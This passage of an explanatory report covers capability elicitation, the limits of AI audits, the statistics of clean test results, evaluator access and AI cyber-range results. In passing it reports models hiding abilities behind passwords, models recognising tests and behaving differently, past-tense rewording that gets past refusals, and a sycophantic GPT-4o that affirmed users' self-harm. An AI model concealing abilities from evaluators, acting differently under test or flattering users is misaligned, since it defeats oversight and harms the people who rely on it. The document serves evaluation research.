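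The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured score can be too high. This can happen when test questions have leaked, or when testers pick the best of many prompts using the same questions they use for the final score. A model that guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions gets about 50 right, but the best of 20 such attempts would typically get about 59. Careful testers therefore choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another.

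Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so it is hard to tell how much a given technique for bringing out abilities misses. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) got round this by training language models to hide certain known abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to bring the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer for it both did fairly well, but directly altering the network's internal activity was not effective. An ability that someone has hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has noticed, so the techniques might rank differently on ordinary models. Hofstätter and colleagues also point to numerous cases of people bringing out abilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

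### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia test are not the same amount of progress. To compare techniques, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute would have had the same effect:

1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score *p*.
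2. Apply the technique and measure the new score *p\**.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% on a test without a calculator and 55% with one, and reaching 55% without the calculator would have taken 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is 5. Published results often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

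| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent that plans and learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
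| Second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains also apply to fewer tasks than gains from extra compute, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic while five times the training compute would help with nearly everything. The survey did not establish how large the gains are when several techniques are combined, or how they change as models grow. Chain of thought, for example, helps small models much less.

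Epoch AI has since applied the same measure to reasoning training. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. That is in line with the earlier figures, though some of the gain may come from new skills learned during reasoning training rather than from elicitation.

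### Computing time and tools in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study of computing time comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens per attempt than benchmarks usually allow. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. The models could also submit new answers again and again. The table gives the average gain from the usual limit to the new one, taking the top of the range where the usual limit varies:

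| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

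The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, so their small gains are no surprise. On HealthBench, though, over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that extra time helps where a model can search, use tools or check its own work, but they don't rule out that another set-up would have produced a larger gain on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 problems and the models' results varied widely.

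Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. They solved harder problems and solved them more reliably, but their token use fell less consistently. A test with a tight token limit may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

AISI found a larger effect on its own cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The limit also affects forecasts, because the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This may explain part of the error in AISI's earlier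 projections.

More elaborate scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's actions to a computer and return the results, do not always help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product did better, at least with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A simple set-up can evidently be good enough, but METR had to run the comparison to find out.

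### What evaluators recommend

In early guidelines, METR (2024) advises testers to use the best-performing version of a model and its scaffold, then read the failures and sort them by how easily more elicitation could fix them. For example, a model that fails because it used the wrong format for a tool may still have the skill being tested. METR also recommends a safety margin for improvements that the developer, or someone who has stolen the model, might make later.

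AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists the institute's standard techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise each other. Its checklist also includes a baseline, a pilot study and a record of failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat them. More recently, AISI has begun to test models at several token limits and to look for the smallest limit beyond which a model solves no new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues want published results to give the whole curve of score against tokens and to state how many attempts the model had and what feedback it got.

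Researchers have not settled how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that there will always be some way to improve a score and no clear place to stop. AISI similarly adjusts its effort to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. Both approaches give testers a target, but testers have to guess what attackers will be able to do over the years a model is in use.

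### Whether the ability belongs to the helper

With enough help, a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested. If the prompt contains the answer, the model only has to copy it, and if a calculator does the sums, the score reflects the calculator's work. A sceptic could extend this objection to elicitation in general, and conclude that a high score after much effort by experts reflects the experts' ability rather than the model's.

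The objection fails for "Let's think step by step" because the sentence is the same for every question, so it can't contain any of the answers. Other kinds of help can be judged by how much information they supply. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned only small numbers of randomly chosen parameters. Adjusting 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 characters of plain text, which is enough to hint at what to do but hardly enough to teach a new subject.

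*Bits That Count* (2026) measures this with excess description length, which is roughly the number of bits of generally useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning. (The theory is in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026).) Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. By this standard, fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could well be teaching. But even a small amount of information can be hard to find, and the five words that raised GPT-3's scores took about two years to become widely known.

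Feedback is a more doubtful kind of help. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, which an examiner would not do. This made little difference on FrontierMath, where a larger budget raised the score by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of that gain depended on feedback. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of the submitted answers was right, and a user who can't recognise the right answer would not get that benefit. However, a user can often check whether a computer program or a cyberattack works by trying it.

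The case is harder when the helper is a stronger model. Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 agent read web pages about a benchmark and write instructions for it, and gave these to three weaker models. Average scores on 29 datasets rose by 17.8 points over direct prompting. "Let's think step by step" alone accounted for about 11 of those points, and GPT-4's instructions for the other 6.5. The agent wrote one set of instructions per dataset or subset and had no correct answers to work from, so it could not have solved the individual questions. But it did contribute something, since scores fell on all three datasets the researchers checked when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions. Even then, scores stayed above those for "Let's think step by step" alone.

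When one model succeeds with another's help, both contribute to the result, and a scientist who wants to know what the first model has learned can reasonably subtract the helper's share. Safety assessors need to determine whether people who might misuse the model can get the same help, and whether they could do the harm without the model. Anyone can use a public prompt or a free calculator, so an ability that needs only these is effectively available to every user of the model. If the model succeeds only when a specialist corrects it at each step, a novice gains much less, and the specialist may not have needed the model.

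## Why audits miss capabilities nobody anticipated

An auditor systematically and independently examines a model, its developer or its applications, and reports the findings to those concerned. Auditors have to decide what to examine, but nobody can write a complete list for a model that will attempt any task a user describes. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) argue in *Auditing large language models* that checking such a model only against rules, or only once, gives weak assurance, and that auditing has to continue after release. They are right, although emergence is not the best reason for this.

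### Audits built around a purpose

AI audits developed around systems that perform a single task. New York City, for example, requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. The auditor of a program that ranks job applicants knows its inputs, its intended outputs and which failures matter, such as ranking women below equally qualified men. The auditor can therefore work from a finite list of checks, though it may be long.

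Mökander and colleagues describe two common kinds of audit. In a functionality audit, auditors examine what a system is for, and in an impact audit, they measure its effects on people and the environment. Neither works well for a language model that nobody has yet built into a product. Its developer can't list its purposes, because other companies will turn it into tutors, medical assistants and programming tools. Auditors also can't observe the effects of products that don't exist yet.

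Compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, have a similar weakness. Mökander and colleagues consider them insufficient on their own, partly because there were few rules for language models in 2023 and partly because the rules of any one sector apply to only some of a model's uses. The shortage of rules is less serious now that the European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. But a model can still pass every required test and be able to do something that no rule covers. Mökander and colleagues therefore also want risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong.

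Mökander and colleagues also want outsiders to do the auditing, because a company may ignore its own auditors when their advice threatens its business. The outsiders still need the company's cooperation, since it has most of the relevant knowledge. Auditing only the finished products would not be enough, they argue, because some problems, such as flaws in the training data, are best dealt with before anyone builds a product on the model.

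### Governance, model and application audits

Their proposal combines three types of audit:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | When | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | Before release | Staff, documents and training data |
| Model | The model's abilities and limitations, and its training data | After initial training, before release | The model and its training data |
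| Application | The purpose and effects of a product built on the model | Before and after the product's launch | Often only the product's inputs and outputs |

Each audit supplies information for the others. If a model audit finds that a model often invents drug doses, the auditor of a medical product built on it can check whether the product's makers have dealt with the problem. If the product's records then show a new kind of mistake, those records go back to the model's developer, and a governance audit checks that the developer has a procedure for acting on them.

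Most of this scheme would still miss an ability that nobody anticipated. The model audit covers performance, robustness to unusual prompts, the security of the training data and truthfulness, using existing tests such as the 817-question TruthfulQA. Mökander and colleagues deliberately chose characteristics that auditors can assess with available methods, which makes audits repeatable but leaves out any ability for which no test exists. If "initial training" means pretraining alone, the audit also comes too early, because later training now accounts for much of a model's skill at mathematics.

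Monitoring a product in use is much more likely to reveal an unexpected capability. But Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer, but application audits only selectively, so some products would not get this monitoring. The automated version they suggest raises an alarm when outputs exceed predefined limits, and someone has to think of a problem before setting a limit for it.

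A governance audit can help without guessing what a model might do, because the auditor can ask whether the developer has people, time and a procedure for finding out.

### What the emergence dispute changes

Mökander and colleagues give emergent abilities as a reason for auditing models after release. This is a weak reason if "emergent" means that an ability appears above some threshold of model size. The thresholds researchers have reported separate smaller models from larger ones, and a released model's parameters stay fixed unless its developer updates it. A jump in ability between a model with 13 billion parameters and one with 175 billion is a good reason to audit the larger model from scratch, but not to expect that model to change once people are using it.

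Two better reasons to continue auditing are that users attempt tasks the auditor never tried, and that people keep finding prompts, tools and other ways to bring out more of what a model can do. Both would happen even if every ability improved at a steady rate.

The dispute affects how much an auditor can learn from earlier models. A low score for the last model is weak evidence about the next one if abilities really jump, but known tests are more informative if abilities grow smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. An auditor who sees success on a hacking test rise from 2% to 4% to 8% over three models can warn the developer before the rate becomes dangerous. But auditors can see a trend only on tests that somebody has run, so an ability that nobody measured can still surprise them.

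Auditors can infer something about untested tasks because abilities are related. A model that is good at programming and mathematics will probably be good at some similar things that nobody has tried. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated a few underlying abilities from models' scores on many benchmark tasks and used them to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, more accurately than an earlier method did. An auditor could use estimates like these to decide where to look first. However, Kearns tested the predictions only on existing tasks, as the forecasting studies did.

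The other explanations of emergence also affect audits. If a model can do a task only after seeing examples, an audit will miss that ability unless some of the prompts include examples. If developers have trained a model on popular types of test, its scores on those tests are a poor guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor has a model attempt a harmful task 300 times, and it fails every time. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

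$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

At 95% confidence, then, the clean result leaves room for a success rate of up to about 1%. If the rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes at all. The true rate may well be zero, but 300 attempts can't distinguish zero from 1%, and a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. For other test sizes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation:

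| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A million attempts is realistic. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If one in 700 of them tried the task once in a week, there would be a million attempts that week.

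The calculation assumes that users' attempts come from the same mix of prompts, tools and settings as the auditor's. This is doubtful for ordinary users and almost certainly false for attackers, who look for whatever works. Suppose a model can do the task only when the prompt breaks it into steps in a particular way, and then succeeds 80% of the time. If one in 10,000 of the prompts an auditor might write does this, an auditor who tries 300 prompts has a 98% chance of seeing only failures, even though an attacker who knows the method would usually succeed.

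The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 tasks tried ten times each, and the model either can or can't do each task, the auditor has only 30 independent results. The highest plausible share of tasks the model can do is then 9.5%.

Even a perfect test covers only the type of task the auditor chose. If a model failed three million times to write a computer virus, the auditor would learn almost nothing about its skill at blackmail.

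### The gap between tests and use

Researchers have found several cases in which tests poorly reflected how models behaved in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

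In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That figure counts all interactions, so it doesn't show how common the bad answers were. In a third example, models that refuse a harmful request may answer it when it is put in the past tense, so an auditor who mistakes refusal for inability may be badly wrong.

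Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. So although audits may miss dangerous abilities, a high score on a dangerous task may also exaggerate the risk.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that testing cannot yet prove that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or tendency (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It adds that people often discover unexpected abilities after a system is in use.

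One serious miss involved a tendency rather than an ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. OpenAI was an experienced developer with many tests, and sycophancy is not an unusual failure, so rarer problems are probably even easier to miss.

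Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which makes a clean result even harder to interpret.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could close part of this gap if they had enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, examined published evaluation reports and found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it, and days rather than weeks to test it. They divide access to the model into three levels:

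| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Fairly small |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of tokens and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Evaluators could work out details of its design |
| White-box | Also see and change all the internal activity, and fine-tune the model in any way | Evaluators could reconstruct parts of the model, or leak what they learn |

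Evaluators often have only black-box access, so they have to estimate rare events by sampling, which has the same limits as the 300-attempt test. With access to token probabilities, they could calculate the model's chance of producing a short, specific harmful answer, even if that chance is one in a million. This doesn't work for a long task that a model could complete in countless ways.

Time matters most when evaluators are looking for abilities nobody anticipated. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. They run the tests they already have, which only cover abilities somebody has thought of.

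Information about the training data would help evaluators decide what else to test. If they knew that a model had trained on many laboratory protocols, they could test its practical laboratory skills. Developers often keep such details secret, partly for good commercial reasons. They also share little about their own tests. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was of some use, but METR could not learn from it what OpenAI had tested.

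If evaluators get more access, developers have to supervise them and protect their own secrets, and a longer evaluation may delay a release. The model may also change during the evaluation, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risk, for example by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface without copying the model. They infer this largely from practice in other industries, and concede that some of the newer privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

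Governments became more involved in access to new AI models during 2026. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*), so outsiders can't check which abilities it covers. The US government had also asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, and dropped this request only in October (Linford, 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*). An evaluator who depends on government permission can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

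### What developers commit to looking for

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

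All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding previously unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that open-ended testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None committed to a definite process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed.

No company in the study has a good commitment on unknown risks that others could copy. On many other criteria, companies could improve by imitating each other. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

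Most of the frameworks cover two to four areas, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Some of the reasons for leaving out a risk make it hard to add a new one. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it meets certain criteria, including that it be measurable, and a danger that nobody has studied has no established measure. Cohere excludes the risk of AI systems acting on their own or copying themselves because it considers the research still immature. Companies can reasonably put well-understood dangers first, but they also need some way to examine the others.

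Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their practices. They mention that Anthropic described open-ended testing in 2022, but they gave no credit for it because they could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the company still did it. They also assessed an older version of the framework than the one Anthropic published in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but G42 also scored low for finding unknown risks.

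The scores show why a compliance audit based on these documents would be weak, though they don't prove that companies never look for surprises. A developer could keep every promise in its framework without searching for any new kind of risk, and an auditor would have no grounds for complaint.

### Ways to find unanticipated capabilities

Open-ended red teaming is the most direct remedy before release. Red teamers deliberately try to make a model do harmful or surprising things, and in the open-ended version they follow up anything odd instead of working through a list. They can find abilities for which no test exists, but they can cover only a tiny part of what users will try. If a hidden ability shows up in one conversation out of 20,000, a team that holds 5,000 random conversations has a 22% chance of seeing it, and at 15 minutes per conversation the work takes 1,250 hours. Skilled testers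 do better because they don't choose their prompts at random, but nobody can say how much better when they haven't imagined the ability.

More testers help. In a competition that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. However, a broken safeguard is easier to recognise than a new ability, because the rules already define what counts as success. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also call for research on fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release. Such screening would suit evaluators who have only a week, but it is still a research goal.

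Testing during training could show an ability earlier. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, and evaluators need only black-box access to test them. Evaluators could give two successive copies the same few thousand varied prompts and look for the tasks where the answers changed most. This might reveal a new skill that nobody had predicted. It would also cover the period when a company uses a model internally, which matters because leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer to the public.

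Testing early copies of a model takes computing time, staff and repeated access to a secret project. These copies often follow instructions badly, so testers may miss what they can do. A developer may also add tools or further training after the last test.

Monitoring after release covers real use, so nobody has to assume that a test resembles it. An ability that appears in one conversation out of 20,000 will appear about 50 times in a million conversations, but those 50 are hard to notice. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the same million, and nobody can build a precise filter for an ability they don't know about. Reviewing samples of conversations without a fixed list of problems is slower and intrudes on users' privacy, but it is more likely to reveal something new.

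Public information can sometimes serve the same purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an analysis of posts in an online forum about ChatGPT, in which discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply almost six months before the press reported the problem. Anyone who looked could have seen the trend at the time, although such trends are easier to spot in hindsight.

Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it hardly works for models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can't see how people use these models and can't recall them, which is a strong reason to spend more on testing them before release.

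Incident reporting can cover downloadable models too, since it relies on victims, users and security staff to report what went wrong. It costs less than the other remedies, and a report about one company's model can warn other companies. But people report only harms that they notice and can connect to an AI system, so slow or widely spread effects may go unreported. Companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet unless the law requires them to report.

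A good report also lets auditors turn an unexpected finding into a test for the next model, but this helps only if developers run the test and act on the result. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so auditors need to check for known problems as well as new ones.

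## The risks of releasing models with unanticipated capabilities

Even after a good audit, a developer won't know everything a model can do when deciding whether to release it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why developers are likely to release it anyway. The researchers worked at Anthropic, so they had an inside view of the pressures they described.

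### Predictable loss and unpredictable uses

Ganguli and colleagues base their argument on scaling laws. Because the average loss is predictable and a lower loss usually goes with better results on a broad range of tasks, a large training run is a fairly safe investment. But a developer can't forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. They compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on a single day.

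People also find uses that the developer never planned. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them unofficial access to the full model. In an experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found that larger language models were better at recommending products or media with no examples in the prompt, although nobody had built them for that task.

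Ganguli and colleagues list money, research and prestige as motives for building and releasing such models anyway. Their main evidence is a timeline showing that about ten organisations in five countries announced models on the scale of GPT-3, with 100 to 530 billion parameters. Most of these announcements came close together, starting about a year after GPT-3. This is good evidence of a race to build large models but weaker evidence of a race to release them, because the timeline counts announcements, including those of models such as DeepMind's Gopher that were not offered to the public.

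### From an unlisted ability to harm

An ability that is on nobody's list does no damage by itself. Several other things have to happen first, and each depends on a premise that could be false:

| Step | Premise | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability that nobody listed | Training produces abilities that nobody aimed for | Very well |
| Testers miss it before release | No existing test covers it, even indirectly | Well, though related abilities can give hints |
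| The released product still offers it | Safeguards built for known dangers don't block it | Unclear, since a general refusal to help with crime may cover new kinds of crime |
| A user finds it | Users try enough different things, or share what they find | Well, for popular models |
| It adds to what that user could already do | No other tool would have served as well | Differs from case to case |
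| The user does serious damage | Existing defences fail, and nobody reacts in time | Least well |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses much larger disasters, but its rule that evidence for one step does not support the whole path to disaster applies here too. A model's test score therefore can't show that harm will follow.

Harm from any single ability is unlikely because it depends on six doubtful premises all being true. If each had an even chance of being true, one ability in 64 would lead to serious damage. But a general-purpose model has many abilities. With 100 unlisted abilities and the same odds, the chance that at least one leads to serious damage would be 79%, provided they were independent. The odds are invented, but the calculation shows why people who agree about each premise can still disagree about the total risk.

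In early November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI was helping people find far more software flaws than before. The Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use such flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

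Three weeks later, the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with the help of AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that their AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, then, much of the added harm seems to come from familiar abilities becoming cheaper to use, which can happen even when a model doesn't surprise its developer.

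### Trusting a model on a task it does badly

Developers and users can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a model for something it does poorly. A language model answers almost any question fluently, and its success on some tasks makes success on others seem likely. By contrast, a program built only to rank job applicants can't give a medical diagnosis, so nobody will rely on it for one.

Testers need different measurements to guard against the two mistakes:

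| | Missing a dangerous ability | Trusting a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that misleads people | A few failed attempts | High scores on other tasks |
| What testers should measure | The best result a determined user could get | Typical and worst results for ordinary users |
| What a 10% success rate means | Possibly dangerous, if users can keep trying | Far too unreliable to use |

Ganguli and colleagues give a case of misplaced trust with figures. They had language models predict whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would commit another offence within two years. The data came from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that makes such predictions for American courts. The prompts were few-shot and described each defendant in a few words. The largest model had 52 billion parameters:

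| | Accuracy | Black defendants wrongly labelled likely to reoffend | White defendants wrongly labelled likely to reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, told each defendant's race | 63% | 30% | 12.6% |
| COMPAS | 66% | 45% | 24% |

The last two columns cover only defendants who did not reoffend. The accuracy figures are unimpressive compared with always predicting that a defendant will not reoffend. That rule would be right about 55% of the time, since about 45% of the people in this dataset reoffended.

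Ganguli and colleagues found that the model produced fewer false positives than COMPAS for both Black and white people, but its ratio of Black to white false positives was higher, at 2.21 compared with 1.92. When the prompt left out race, the model's ratio fell to 1.5 and its accuracy stayed the same.

Accuracy rose with model size, and from about 12 billion parameters the inequality rose too. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the larger model was better. No court used this model, and the researchers oppose using language models for this purpose. They deliberately chose an extreme example and warn that the dataset contains errors and biases. The experiment shows how easily a general model can be used for a sensitive task and perform it badly, but it does not measure how often people rely on such models.

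### A cyber range that fell on first use

The best-documented surprise of late 2026 involved hacking, which was already widely recognized as a dangerous capability. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which the designers had planted a route in. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security and no planted route.

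AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
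| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The range had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

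Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network gives an attacker less to explore but also fewer ways in.

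The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can plan and complete a long attack against a fairly secure network, but not that a member of the public could use it to break into a well-run company. AISI describes the result as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve on it.

AISI was looking for this ability and still misjudged how soon it would arrive. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI had more warning. In August, after preliminary tests of Astra, it said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

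OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating and released it in mid-November. Outside testers at AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, but AISI did not publish the results until 1 December, two weeks after the release.

### A jump, an all-or-nothing score or a wide gap

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while its successors always did. Taken alone, these results look as abrupt as emergence can be. There are three possible explanations, and all may be partly right.

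One possible explanation is that the score exaggerates the change, because a run counts only if the model completes the whole attack. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and eleven in a row with a rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. In a hypothetical attack of 20 independent steps, a model's success rate would rise from 22% to 76% if its reliability on each step rose from 93% to 98.6%. Real steps are not independent, but a modest improvement in reliability could still produce most of the difference in scores.

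The scoring also doesn't capture progress after the first success. Both Astra models have a perfect score, yet the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much. A measure of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got would help, but partial credit is harder to define on a range with no planted route because there is no fixed list of stages.

Tests that produce intermediate scores give a better idea of the change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on several sets of hacking tasks:

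| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
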